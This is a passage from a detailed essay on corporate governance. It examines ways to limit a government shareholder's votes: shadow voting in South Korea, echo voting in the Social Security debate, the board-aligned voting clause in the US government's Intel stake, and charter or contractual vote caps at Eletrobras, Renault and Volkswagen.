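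South Korean companies wanted proportional voting because of a turnout rule. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes present, and the votes in favour must also represent at least a quarter of the issued shares. *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a quorum in practice. Auditors are especially hard to appoint because the largest shareholder may vote no more than 3% of the shares in their election.

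Suppose the largest shareholder owns 40 of 100 shares, and small investors own the other 60 but vote only 10 of them. In an auditor election the largest shareholder is limited to 3 votes, so a candidate can get at most 13. That is too few, even if the law leaves the 37 excess shares out of the total and requires only a quarter of the remaining 63, or 16 votes. Under shadow voting, the depository would also vote the 50 absent shares, in the same proportion as the votes cast. If 12 of the 13 votes were in favour, it would add about 46 more, and the candidate would win easily.

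Shadow voting thus let companies pass resolutions without persuading many people to vote. *Do the electronic voting systems improve earnings quality?*, a 2018 Korean conference paper, links the practice to weaker shareholder rights. The government planned to abolish it at the end of 2014 but delayed the change for auditor elections at companies that offered electronic voting and sought proxies from all their shareholders. It ended the practice at the end of 2017. South Korea's Financial Services Commission said in *Result of 2018 Annual General Meetings of Listed Companies* (2018) that abolition should encourage small shareholders to take part but could leave some companies short of a quorum.

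The shortages did occur, and they grew each year. Asia Business Daily's *At This Year's First General Meeting, an 'Audit Crisis'* reports that 56 companies failed to appoint auditors or audit committee members in 2018, 149 in 2019 and 315 in 2020. The newspaper's *Auditor Appointment Chaos at Every General Meeting of Shareholders* reports that the share of companies with failed agenda items was 3.7%, 9.4% and 16.8% in those years.

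The end of shadow voting explains only part of this rise. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 meetings, and the 3% rule explains why auditor elections made up more than nine-tenths of that year's failures. Auditors' terms of office may also have contributed, since a company that had appointed an auditor before the end of 2017 needed no new vote until the term ran out. But the figures show how many companies had come to rely on votes that no shareholder had chosen to cast. A company whose largest owner is a state that votes in proportion to the other shareholders could become just as dependent, and then have trouble holding valid meetings if the state stopped voting.

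### The debate over Social Security

In the late 1990s, Americans debated whether any voting rule could keep politics out of a government's shareholdings. The debate arose from a proposal to let Social Security, the federal pension programme, buy shares. Its trust fund could hold only government debt. Six of the 13 members of an official advisory council suggested looking into investing the fund in stocks through a broad market index. The other seven objected, partly because the government might use its votes to influence companies.

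In *Social Security Financing* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the voting options. It noted that an index fund has more reason than most to vote, because it can't sell the shares of a badly run company. Congress could nevertheless ban the government from voting, or let private managers vote under their own guidelines, as they do for the Thrift Savings Fund. Supporters of the plan suggested dividing the shares among many managers so that none would gain too much power. GAO objected that a ban would increase the voting power of the other shareholders, who might take advantage of the government's silence. It added that later policymakers could change whatever rule Congress chose.

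The other shareholders' gain would depend on the size of the government's stake. In GAO's more aggressive scenario, Social Security's holdings would peak at about 3.5% of the stock market. If the government left 3.5% of a company's votes unused, a shareholder with 10% would have about 10.4% of the remaining votes, a negligible gain. In the founder example, leaving the government's 40% unused would turn a 31% holding into 51.7% of the remaining votes. GAO's objection is therefore weak against a broad index fund but strong against a large stake in a single company.

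GAO did not discuss echo voting in its analysis of these options. Orszag and Greenstein (2001) proposed it as one way to "sterilize" the fund's votes, in *The Greenspan Concern Over Public Ownership of Private Assets*, a paper for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank. Private managers would hold the voting rights but would have to vote each company's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Orszag and Greenstein believed this would cancel the effect of the fund's votes. In a count of votes cast, it does, compared with a company in which the government's shares do not exist. But private investors used to own those shares and could vote them independently. Compared with that situation, echo voting strengthens the remaining shareholders just as not voting does, so it does not answer GAO's objection.

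Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, doubted that any safeguard would last. In *On investing the social security trust fund in equities* (1999), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that the risk of interference "probably short of a Constitutional amendment, cannot be eliminated". He pointed to evidence that public pension funds earned lower returns when they had more political appointees as trustees or had to invest some of their money in their own state. He accepted that the Thrift Savings Fund had stayed out of politics, but thought this was because its members would object if anyone put their savings at risk. Social Security pays fixed benefits whatever its investments earn, so pensioners would have little reason to watch them. A fund worth trillions of dollars would also be a more tempting target.

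Greenspan was mostly worried about where the government would invest, which a voting rule does not control. Echo voting would not have stopped Congress from ordering the fund to sell its shares in tobacco companies or to favour firms in certain states.

The economist Robert Reischauer testified at the same hearing in favour of investing in stocks. In *Investing Social Security Reserves in Private Securities*, Reischauer (1999) proposed five layers of protection. Members of an independent board would serve staggered terms of at least ten years, and their one main job would be to select three to ten private managers. The managers would have to follow a broad index and pool the fund's money with that of private clients, who would protest at any meddling. They would also have to vote the shares solely in the economic interest of future pensioners.

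Reischauer conceded that only a constitutional amendment could stop Congress from repealing all this, but he expected repeal to be politically damaging. Orszag and Greenstein made the same argument, noting that Congress could also have repealed the laws that made the Federal Reserve and the Thrift Savings Fund's board independent, but had not. They answered Greenspan's evidence on pension funds with newer research by Alicia Munnell and Annika Sunden, who found that state and local plans had sacrificed returns for social goals in the early 1980s but now seemed to perform as well as private ones.

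Both sides accepted that a later Congress could undo any voting rule, but they disagreed about whether it would. Congress never adopted the plan, so their predictions went untested. The Thrift Savings Fund's record since then supports those who expected Congress to leave the rule alone, although Greenspan had already explained why that fund might be an exception.

Reischauer's case for safeguards is much weaker for a large stake in one company. An index and many competing managers can protect a fund that owns a little of everything, but a ministry that has bought 10% of a chipmaker has already chosen its company, and no private clients have pooled their savings with it. The ministry could still have an independent board and a rule on voting, but those two safeguards would have to provide the protection of all five layers. Reischauer also argued that Congress had little reason to meddle through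 share votes because it could already tax, regulate or subsidise any company it wished to influence. That is a good reason not to fear an index fund's votes, but also a reason to doubt that echo voting alone would keep a government out of a company's affairs.

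## Promises to stay passive or to vote with the board

When the US Commerce Department took shares in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote them as the board recommends, with a few exceptions. Under this arrangement, called board-aligned voting, the company's directors decide how the government votes, whereas under an echo rule the other shareholders do. Intel also described the stake as "passive ownership", which sounds like a passive-ownership pledge, a shareholder's promise not to seek influence over the company. Such a pledge usually covers board seats and inside information as well as votes.

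### The size of the Intel stake

The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the SEC with the full agreement attached. The government agreed to pay Intel about $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was early payment of grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million ordinary shares and a warrant to buy more.

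The usual figure for the stake, 9.9%, overstates the government's voting power. It seems to be the new shares divided by the shares that existed before the deal, which numbered 4,361 million in March 2025 (Intel, 2025). If the total includes the new shares, the stake was about 9.0%.

The government also could not vote all of the shares immediately. The department received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August 2025, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing. Intel holds the other 158.7 million in escrow, releasing one to the department for every $20 it receives under Secure Enclave. The department cannot vote a share until it is released. If some of the money never arrives, the department gets half of the remaining shares and Intel cancels the rest.

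By March 2026, 149.4 million shares were still in escrow, according to Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The government could therefore vote about 283.9 million shares.

Intel has since diluted the government's stake by selling more stock. It sold $5.0 billion of shares to the chip designer Nvidia, as Intel (2026) reported with its annual results. In August 2026 it sold another 242.1 million shares at $95 each, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). The last row of the table adds the August shares to the 5,026 million that Intel (2026) counted in April, and assumes that no more shares have left escrow since March.

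| Date | Shares the government could vote | Share of all votes | Stake including escrowed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing, August 2025 | 274.6 million | about 5.9% | about 9.0% |
| annual meeting, 2026 | 283.9 million | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| after the August 2026 offering | 283.9 million | about 5.4% | about 8.0% |

### Voting shares, despite the label

The government's Intel shares are ordinary common stock. Intel has one class of shares with one vote each, and its proxy statement lists the government as having "sole voting power" over its holding. People often call these non-voting shares, a mistake the Trump administration encouraged. It stressed that the stake gave the Commerce Department no voting rights, according to Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong*.

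Unlike non-voting stock, the government's Intel shares therefore count towards the total and the quorum, and they normally add to the board's side.

"Passive" is also too strong a word. Intel promised "no Board representation or other governance or information rights" in a press release quoted by Ars Technica. The agreement gives the department no board seat and no right to inside information, but it appears to contain no promise by the department not to ask for them or buy more shares. A private investor who signs a full passive-ownership pledge usually promises to do neither.

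The department could even nominate a director. Intel lets shareholders who have held 3% of its stock for three years put their own candidates on the company's ballot, for up to a fifth of the board seats. The government could qualify in August 2028. It would have to vote against its own candidate unless the board recommended that person, but the nomination might still influence other shareholders, who would know whom the government wanted.

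### What the department promised

Section 4.6 of the agreement requires the department to attend every meeting where shareholders vote on a nomination or proposal. It must vote all its covered shares for each nominee and proposal that the board recommends, and against any that the board does not. The clause also applies when shareholders act without a meeting. For example, if an activist investor asks shareholders to replace the directors by written consent, the department may not sign the consent unless the board recommends it.

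The duty covers votes on directors and mergers, which the Treasury could cast as it pleased at Citigroup. It therefore limits ministers much more tightly, and they cannot use the government's votes to choose the board unless an exception applies.

Under the clause, the duty covers only the shares that Intel issued under the agreement and any shares the department receives through the warrant. If the department bought Intel stock on the market, it could apparently vote those shares freely. Intel's summary of the deal describes the duty more broadly, as covering any common stock the department holds.

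The clause also binds only the Commerce Department. It would not cover shares bought by the Pentagon or any Intel shares that private managers vote for the Thrift Savings Fund.

### The exceptions

Three exceptions let the department vote as it wishes. One covers votes on whether Intel should do something that would break the agreement or the warrant, and another covers votes that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under them. Both protect the department's bargain, and neither would often arise at an ordinary annual meeting.

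The remaining exception is much broader. It covers any vote "seeking to reject, disclaim, unwind, terminate or otherwise materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the federal government. A shareholder proposal that Intel stop making chips for the Pentagon would clearly qualify. A merger with a foreign company might too, if the government said it would no longer trust the merged company with secret work.

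On its natural reading, the exception does not cover the election of a director whom the president dislikes, because the vote itself must be intended to damage the relationship, and re-electing a director is not. But the government is one of the two parties to the relationship and can make it worse whenever it likes. A department that wanted to vote against a director could then argue that the director's presence was doing the damage. The clause does not say who decides whether an exception applies, so the department would make the first judgement when it filled in its ballot.

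Under a separate term, the department need never vote in a way that is inconsistent with "applicable Laws". The agreement defines "Laws" to include administrative orders and "requests" from any governmental authority, "whether or not having the force of law", and the US government is one of those authorities. On a literal reading, the White House could ask the department to oppose a nominee, and the department could then treat the request as a law that prevented it from voting with the board.

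A court might well reject that reading. The definition resembles ones used in loan agreements to make a borrower comply with everything its regulators want. In the voting clause, it would let the government escape its promise by issuing a letter to itself, and courts are reluctant to read a contract so that one side has promised nothing. Still, the wording gives the department an argument that it would not have had if the exception were limited to statutes, regulations and court orders.

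The department and Intel can amend the voting clause together in writing, without asking the other shareholders. The department can also amend the agreement alone, but only as far as a later federal statute requires. On the day the deal closed, they amended Intel's earlier grant agreement to remove project milestones and the government's right to a share of certain profits. That amendment did not change the voting clause, and there is no sign of a later change to it.

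Intel's officers also lack the proxy that let Citigroup's executives correct a breach themselves, so Intel would have to go to court if the government broke the agreement. Intel warned investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain".

### Limits on selling, and the warrant

The department could not sell any of its shares for the first year. Since 27 August 2026 it has been able to sell those outside escrow, but only through broadly syndicated offerings or government auctions that spread the shares among many buyers. It apparently still held its shares in November. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, at about $24 billion, down from $61 billion in June.

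These limits make it harder for the government to escape its voting promise by selling the block to a political ally just before an important meeting, which Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal did not prevent. In a wide public offering, the government cannot easily choose who gets the votes.

Section 4.6 applies only while the department owns the shares, so a buyer gets a normal vote, as with the Treasury's promise in the 2008 bank rescue. The clause has no other end date, so the board can count on the government's support for as long as the department keeps the shares.

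The warrant covers up to 240.5 million shares at $20 each and lasts five years. The department can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrant mainly makes it expensive for Intel to sell control of that business.

The warrant would probably give the government fewer than 240.5 million additional votes. Intel can choose to settle in cash, and the department would then get no new shares. If Intel settles in stock, it hands over only enough shares to cover the profit. At a market price of $50, the profit is $30 a share, or about $7.2 billion in total, so Intel would issue 144.3 million shares. The department would have to vote those with the board as well.

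### The 2026 annual meeting

Intel held its first annual meeting with the government as a shareholder on 13 May 2026. Shareholders elected all 11 of the board's nominees, approved its four other proposals and rejected three proposals from shareholders, all as the board had recommended. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the meeting gives only vote totals, so it does not show how the Commerce Department voted.

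The department had about 283.9 million votes. A proposal for a report on Intel's exposure to China received 94.4 million votes in favour and 29.7 million abstentions, so the department cannot have cast its whole block for the proposal or abstained with it. It either voted against the proposal, as the agreement required, or did not vote.

The same test rules out a block vote against the board on 13 of the 18 decisions, including ten of the 11 director elections. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, received only 22.6 million votes against, nine months after President Trump had told him to resign. The eleventh director, Steve Sanghi, received 281.7 million votes against, which is slightly less than the government's holding but too close to prove much.

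That leaves four decisions on which the department could have opposed the board without the totals showing it. These were the advisory vote on executive pay, the employee share plan that drew the most opposition, and shareholder proposals on human rights and on separating the roles of chair and chief executive. There is no evidence that it did. The department could settle the matter by publishing its ballot, as Sweden's AP7 does.

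Even a complete record would be a weak test of the promise, because the government had nothing to gain by breaking it. The closest vote was on the share plan, which passed by 2,715 million votes to 507 million. If the department voted for the plan, switching its votes would still have left a majority of about three to one. No rival slate of directors stood for election.

### Why voting with the board is not neutral

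Board-aligned voting keeps ministers from choosing how to vote, but it gives the government's votes to the existing directors when other shareholders try to replace them. Suppose the state holds 10 shares in a company, the other shareholders cast 60 votes, and some of those shareholders want to replace the board. The state's 10 votes go to the existing directors, so the challengers need more than 35 of the 70 votes, all from the other shareholders. That is more than 58.3% of the other shareholders' votes.

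| The state's 10 shares | Votes the challengers need from the other 60 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| vote with the board | more than 35 | 58.3% |
| stay unvoted, or echo the others | more than 30 | 50% |
| vote with the challengers | more than 25 | 41.7% |

The board can therefore survive with only 25 of the 60 other votes. In general, if the state casts s votes for the board and the other shareholders cast v votes, challengers need more than (v + s)/2 votes, which is a fraction 1/2 + s/(2v) of the other shareholders' votes. The board's advantage is larger when the state has a bigger stake or when fewer of the other shareholders vote. If the other shareholders cast only 40 votes, for example, challengers need more than 62.5% of them.

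If a state promises to vote with the board and holds a large enough stake, the board cannot lose. If the state holds 40 of 100 shares, challengers need more than 50 of the other 60, even when every share is voted. If the other shareholders cast only 40 votes, challengers can only tie, even if they win all 40.

The effect at Intel is smaller but not trivial. In the director elections of May 2026, shareholders cast about 3,230 million votes, including abstentions. If the government's 283.9 million were among them, the other shareholders cast about 2,946 million. At the same turnout, challengers would need about 54.8% of the other shareholders' votes to replace the board, or about 57.4% if the government could also vote the escrowed shares.

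A promise to vote with the board makes mergers that the board recommends easier to approve. Suppose a company has 100 outstanding votes and a merger needs 51. If the state holds 10 shares and must vote in favour, supporters need 41 votes from the other 90. They would need 46 if the state's shares were non-voting. The promise also makes a hostile takeover harder, because the bidder will often have to replace directors who oppose the bid, and the state's shares count against the bidder.

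Intel warned investors in its 2025 filing that the government's duty to vote with the board would "reduce the voting influence of other stockholders" and that the government's stake might discourage deals that would benefit those stockholders.

One of those shareholders has sued. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that the directors approved a deal that helped them keep their own seats. He says they could have issued non-voting stock or neutralised the votes in some other way, but "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. His main, broader claim is that no law allowed the government to take the shares and that the directors gave in to threats. He wants the court to cancel the shares.

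Intel's directors can reply that their seats were safe anyway. Even Sanghi won 91% of the votes for or against him, and would have won about 90% without the government's shares. The clause would matter to the directors in a future contest, when they may need the extra votes. Paisner is right that they had a more neutral option, an echo clause like Citigroup's, which would have required different wording but no new class of stock.

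There are still reasons to prefer Intel's clause. The board publishes its recommendations before the meeting, so the department knows how to vote and Intel can see at once whether a ballot complies. An echo rule requires someone to calculate a ratio after everyone else has voted. Directors who have just accepted a government as one of their largest shareholders may fear its vote more than they value fairness to challengers. If the alternative is a minister who votes on political grounds, the other shareholders might accept some bias towards the board.

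Critics in Congress, by contrast, thought the government had given up too much. In a letter to the Commerce Department, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, they complained that the government would have neither a board seat nor "an independent voting right", despite its large investment. They also objected that the deal released Intel from most of its obligations under the grants. A government can protect the public's interest through contract terms as well as votes, and in this deal it gave up much of both.

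The biggest weakness of board-aligned voting is that it assumes an independent board. If officials persuade the directors to recommend a merger, the promise requires the department to vote for it, which adds the government's votes to a decision that the government itself obtained. The Intel deal shows why the board's independence matters. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports from court documents that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to think of the offer as a negotiation. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms.

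Paisner filed his suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the department moved it to federal court in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. A hearing is set for 10 December. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* calls the case welcome because Congress has done little to question the legal basis of such stakes. If Paisner gets the stake cancelled, the government will lose its votes along with its shares.

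### Promises that a regulator monitors

American bank regulators obtain passive-ownership pledges from large asset managers, whose index funds can come to hold a large share of a bank's stock. The managers promise not to try to control the bank, and a regulator monitors their compliance. Unlike Intel's agreement, these pledges don't require the shareholder to support the company's directors, so they need not protect the directors from other shareholders.

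Monitoring a promise to stay passive matters as much as how the promise is worded. A bank may not want to accuse one of its largest shareholders of meddling, but a regulator can investigate without the bank's help. Intel has to do its own monitoring. The banking model would be hard to copy when the shareholder is the federal government, because the regulator might answer to the same president as the department it monitors. An inspector outside the president's control, or a duty to publish every ballot, would come closer to that model.

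The Commerce Department has not used Intel's formula for all of its later stakes. Its July 2026 announcement left the voting terms unclear, but its October letters of intent describe the planned shares as non-voting. Such shares would generally favour neither the directors nor their challengers.

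## Ceilings on the number of votes a state may cast

A voting cap limits how many votes a state may cast, but the state can vote them as it likes. Intel's agreement, by contrast, determines which way the Commerce Department votes.

A ceiling on ownership, unlike a ceiling on votes, limits how many shares the state may hold. The state can vote all the shares it holds unless another rule prevents it. AP7's 10% limit and the 50% limit in the Senate's defence bill are ceilings on ownership. Norway's oil fund, the Swedish buffer funds that back the main state pension, and Canadian pension funds have also long had limits on the size of their stakes.

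A state under a voting cap can keep a large stake in a company and collect all the dividends, whereas a state that reaches an ownership ceiling has to stop buying shares or start selling them. Voting caps therefore suit a government that already owns much of a company, perhaps after a rescue or a partial privatisation, and doesn't want to sell.

### Why a cap of ten votes gives more than 10%

Suppose a state owns 30 of a company's 100 shares but may vote only 10 of them. If the other shareholders vote all 70 of theirs, the state casts 10 of the 80 votes, or 12.5%. If the state owned only 10 shares and all 100 were voted, it would cast 10%. The 20 unvoted shares increase the weight of every vote cast, including the state's.

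To hold the state to 10% of the votes cast, the cap has to be lower. If the other shareholders cast 70 votes and the state casts x, then x/(70 + x) must equal 0.1, so x is about 7.8. In general, if the other shareholders cast v votes and the state may cast a fraction p of the total, its limit is pv/(1 − p) votes. This limit falls when the other shareholders cast fewer votes.

| Votes cast by the others | State's share if it casts 10 votes | Votes that would give the state 10% |
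|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12.5% | 7.8 |
| 50 | 16.7% | 5.6 |
| 30 | 25.0% | 3.3 |

A cap on the share of votes cast is stricter than a cap on the number of shares voted, but it is awkward to apply because nobody knows how many votes will be cast until the other shareholders have voted. Echo voting has the same problem. A cap on the number of shares voted is easier to apply because the state and the company know the figure before the meeting.

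When a decision needs a majority of the votes outstanding, the threshold also depends on whether the state's 20 excess shares count toward the total. If they do, a merger needs 51 of the 80 votes that anyone can cast, or 63.8%. If they don't, it needs 41, or 51.3%. In Delaware, a cap in the charter removes the excess shares from the total, but a promise in a contract does not. This is because the Delaware Code measures the required majority in votes rather than shares when a charter gives a share more or less than one vote.

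### Caps in the charter

Delaware has let companies cap shareholders' votes in their charters at least since a dispute over the Providence and Worcester, a small New England railway. Under a rule dating from 1844, its shareholders had one vote for each of their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. Nobody could vote more than a quarter of the company's shares. The largest shareholder was Penn Central, a bankrupt rival railway. Its trustees held 28% of the shares but had only about 3% of the votes, according to *Baker v. Providence & Worcester Company* (Quillen, 1976).

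The trustees sued, arguing that a Delaware company could give different voting rights to different classes of stock but not to shares within the same class. Quillen, who headed the Court of Chancery, agreed. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision the next year. Chief Justice Herrmann (1977), in *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*, reasoned that the charter limited the stockholder's voting rights rather than those of the stock itself, since the same share would carry a full vote if a small shareholder held it. The Delaware Code lets a charter depart from one vote per share, and Herrmann found nothing in it that ruled out a limit based on the size of a holding.

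Herrmann's distinction is useful to a government that expects to sell its shares. As in Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal, the shares regain their votes once smaller investors own them.

The railway's rule applied to any large shareholder, but a cap on the government alone would depend on who the shareholder is. The Delaware courts considered such a rule at Bumble, a dating-app company whose charter gives ten votes per share to its founder and the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote per share to everyone else. A shareholder challenged this as "identity-based voting" and lost. A Delaware company could therefore probably adopt a cap that names the government, provided its board and shareholders approve the charter amendment.

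### Brazil's government at Eletrobras

Brazil has used a charter cap to limit its own government's votes. In 2021 Congress passed a law to privatise Eletrobras, Latin America's largest electricity company (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 14.182, de 12 de julho de 2021*, 2021). The company was to sell new shares and the government was to buy none, which would shrink the government's stake. The law made privatisation conditional on a new charter rule that no shareholder or group of shareholders may cast votes worth more than 10% of the voting shares. The government could not vote on that rule, which left the decision to the private shareholders.

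The government kept about 42% of the ordinary shares but could vote fewer than a quarter of them. If every other shareholder voted, the government would cast 10 of every 68 votes, or 14.7%.

The cap takes effect without a lawsuit. Under the charter of AXIA Energia (formerly Eletrobras), the chair of a shareholder meeting does not count votes above the limit. A government that disagrees has to go to court, and the result of the meeting stands in the meantime. The cap also applies when calculating the total number of possible votes, so leaving out the government's excess votes doesn't block decisions.

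Brazil's president challenged Eletrobras' 10% voting cap in court, arguing that it breached the government's property rights and that the government's votes should match the public money invested. The Supreme Court judge in charge of the case sent the two sides to mediation, and they signed a settlement in March 2025. The settlement, set out in Eletrobras' *Mediation and Conciliation Chamber of the Federal Public Administration* (2025), keeps the cap. The government can elect three of the ten directors in a separate vote, but takes no part in electing the others. Its three seats drop to two if its stake falls below 30%, and to none below 20%.

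The government previously had no seats on the board, according to Reuters' *Eletrobras has enough shareholders votes to approve deal with Brazil, filing shows* (2025). The settlement also benefited Eletrobras by suspending an agreement that required it to help finance Angra 3, an unfinished nuclear plant. The other shareholders approved the deal by a large majority in April 2025, with the government again unable to vote. The Supreme Court ratified it in December, as Correio Braziliense's *União com mais assentos na Eletrobras* (2025) reports.

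The cap survived a direct challenge by a head of government, which a mere policy would not have done. But the president still got 30% of the board seats, which a limit on votes did nothing to prevent. The case also did not settle whether the cap was constitutional. The judge, Nunes Marques (2025), notes in *Acordo na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.385*, his opinion recommending ratification, that neither side conceded any legal argument.

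### The French state at Renault

France agreed by contract to cap its votes at Renault after a dispute over double voting rights. French law gives two votes to each share that an investor has held for more than two years, unless the company's shareholders opt out. Renault's management wanted shareholders to opt out. In April 2015 the state raised its stake from 15% to nearly 20% and defeated the proposal, as Just Auto's *France* reports. This angered Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, which owned 15% of Renault but could not vote its shares. IndustryWeek's *Renault, Nissan, France Reach Agreement on Voting Rights* describes the compromise of December 2015, in which the state accepted the cap and Nissan's shares remained non-voting.

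Renault and the state signed the contract in February 2016. According to Groupe Renault's *2020 Universal Registration Document*, the contract let the state freely cast up to 17.9% of exercisable votes when turnout was 70% or less, and up to 20% when it was higher. Without the contract, the state would have had 28.6% of exercisable votes at the end of 2020 despite owning 15% of the shares, because its shares carried double votes and Nissan's still carried none.

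On ordinary resolutions, the state cast half of its excess votes for and half against. On resolutions that needed a two-thirds majority, it cast two-thirds for and one-third against. Votes split in the same ratio as the threshold for passing can't change whether a resolution passes. If the free votes are 31 to 29, another five on each side make it 36 to 34. This is simpler than echo voting, because the ratio doesn't depend on how anyone else votes.

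BNP Paribas Securities Services helped Renault run the system by holding the state's shares in seven accounts, one for the votes that were always free and six for the rest. On a capped resolution, half of the excess votes were always cast in favour and a third were always cast against. The remaining sixth were cast against if the resolution needed only a simple majority, and in favour if it needed two-thirds.

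The cap of 17.9% or 20% was a fraction of all exercisable votes, and many shareholders don't vote, so the state had more power than those percentages suggest. The table uses the state's position at the end of 2020 and leaves out its neutral votes, which could not affect the result.

| Turnout | State's free votes | Other shareholders' votes | State's share of the votes that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
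| 50% | 17.9 | 21.4 | 45.5% |
| 60% | 17.9 | 31.4 | 36.3% |
| 70% | 17.9 | 41.4 | 30.2% |
| 80% | 20.0 | 51.4 | 28.0% |

At 70% turnout, the state's opponents needed 71.6% of the other shareholders' votes to win, instead of the 84.5% they would have needed without the cap. The cap meaningfully reduced the state's power, but the state remained by far the strongest voter. Turnout near 70% is realistic for Renault, whose 2025 annual meeting had 74% turnout (Renault Group, 2025).

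The contract also left many subjects uncapped. According to Groupe Renault, the state could cast all its votes on dividends, its own board representatives and sales of significant assets. At extraordinary meetings, which change the company's charter, the cap applied only to fairly routine items. It was suspended during any takeover bid. The cap mainly kept the state from dominating the ordinary business of the annual meeting, including the election of the other directors.

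If the state broke the contract, Renault could seek to have the state's shares converted into a form that carried no double votes for two years. On the 2020 figures, this would have cut the state's share of the exercisable votes from 28.6% to about 16.7%, which is less than the cap allowed. This gave ministers a reason to respect the cap, since exceeding it in one vote could mean two years of reduced voting power.

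The cap on the French state's votes at Renault has probably lapsed. It could end if Nissan voted its Renault shares or if the two companies' old alliance agreement was terminated, among other events. In November 2023, a new agreement replaced the old one and let Nissan vote its shares (Renault Group, 2023).

### The British Treasury at Royal Bank of Scotland

A government can also limit its votes by taking non-voting shares. After rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland in the financial crisis, the British government held 90.6 billion of its shares in March 2011, but 51 billion of these were non-voting "B" shares. According to LittleSis, an online database of corporate and political connections, the government had 83% of the economic interest and 67% of the votes.

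The government could pass ordinary resolutions alone with either 83% or 67% of the votes. The difference mattered only for special resolutions, such as changes to the company's constitution, which in Britain need 75% of the votes cast. With 83%, the government could have passed those alone too. With 67%, it needed some support from other shareholders if everybody voted, but none if fewer than about 68% of the other votes were cast.

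A limit set above one half therefore protects against changes to the company's basic rules but does little else. The government still chose the board, and could do so for at least another decade. In May 2021, after selling some shares, it owned 54.8% of the bank, by then renamed NatWest, according to NatWest Group's *UK Government ownership*.

### Volkswagen's cap, which protected the state

A cap can also strengthen a government if it limits other shareholders more than the government. The best-known example is the Volkswagen Law, which West Germany passed in 1960 when it privatised the carmaker. The law stopped any shareholder from casting votes for more than 20% of the company's capital. At the time, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony owned 20% each, so the cap took no votes away from either.

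Suppose no shareholder may cast more than 20 votes, and a buyer acquires 60 of 100 shares, Lower Saxony keeps its 20 and small investors own the other 20. If everyone votes, the buyer and Lower Saxony cast 20 votes each, although the buyer owns three times as many shares. Lower Saxony therefore has a third of the votes cast with a fifth of the shares.

The Volkswagen Law also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, which ordinarily need 75% at German companies. Lower Saxony could therefore block such a decision with its 20%, whereas at another company it would have needed more than 25%. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, the body that oversees the managers, as long as they owned any shares.

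The European Commission sued Germany at the European Court of Justice and won in October 2007. The court accepted that the cap and the 80% rule might each, on its own, help or hurt any shareholder. Together, however, they gave public shareholders considerable influence for a smaller investment than general company law required. *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (European Court of Justice, 2007) explains that this was liable to deter investors from other member states.

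Germany argued that the Volkswagen law merely recorded a private agreement. It told the court that workers and trade unions had once claimed ownership of the company, and had given up their claims in 1959 in return for protection against a single dominant shareholder. In *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (European Court of Justice, 2007), the court held that the agreement became a state measure once parliament enacted it, because the original parties could no longer change it by themselves. Germany also failed to show that protecting workers required a permanent public stake with special powers.

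According to the same judgment, German law lets only unlisted companies cap votes in their charters. A listed German company would therefore need a special statute to copy the Eletrobras rule, and that statute would have to satisfy the European rules on capital. A cap that reduced only the government's own power would be much easier to defend, because it would not deter private investors as Volkswagen's did.

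Germany then dropped the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% majority, as Just Auto's *Germany* reported when the government approved the new draft. The Commission sued again, but in 2013 the court held that Germany had complied with the earlier ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission loses Volkswagen Law case* (2013). Lower Saxony thus kept its veto over major decisions.

### When a capped state still decides

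Low turnout is the most common reason a state can still decide a vote despite a cap. Like the government's block at Intel, a capped block makes up a larger share of the votes cast when fewer of the other shareholders vote. If the state may cast 10 votes and the others cast 30, its opponents need more than 20 of those 30, or more than two-thirds, to win. If the others cast fewer than 10, the state cannot lose.

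Scattered ownership has a similar effect even when turnout is high. A shareholder with 25 votes can outvote a state that has 10. Many small investors could also outvote the state together, but they would have to agree, and few of them have enough money at stake to organise the rest. If they cast 60 votes and split 33 to 27, whichever side the state joins wins.

A voting cap that applies to every shareholder can help preserve the government's influence. At Eletrobras, neither the government nor any private investor may cast more than 10% of the votes, so no single investor can outvote the government. A cap on the government alone would allow a private investor to cast more votes than the government, but that investor might then control the company. Which rule is better depends on whether the other shareholders are more worried about control by the state or by one of themselves.

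A voting cap is harder to apply to allied shareholders. Under the Volkswagen Law's 20% cap, the federal government and Lower Saxony could each vote 20%, which put 40% of the votes in public hands. Private investors can also get around a cap by dividing their holdings. In the Providence and Worcester case, Quillen mentioned a suggestion that many of the railway's shareholders had split large holdings into small blocks, which would have kept their full votes. A government could do the same by spreading its shares among ministries, state banks and public pension funds.

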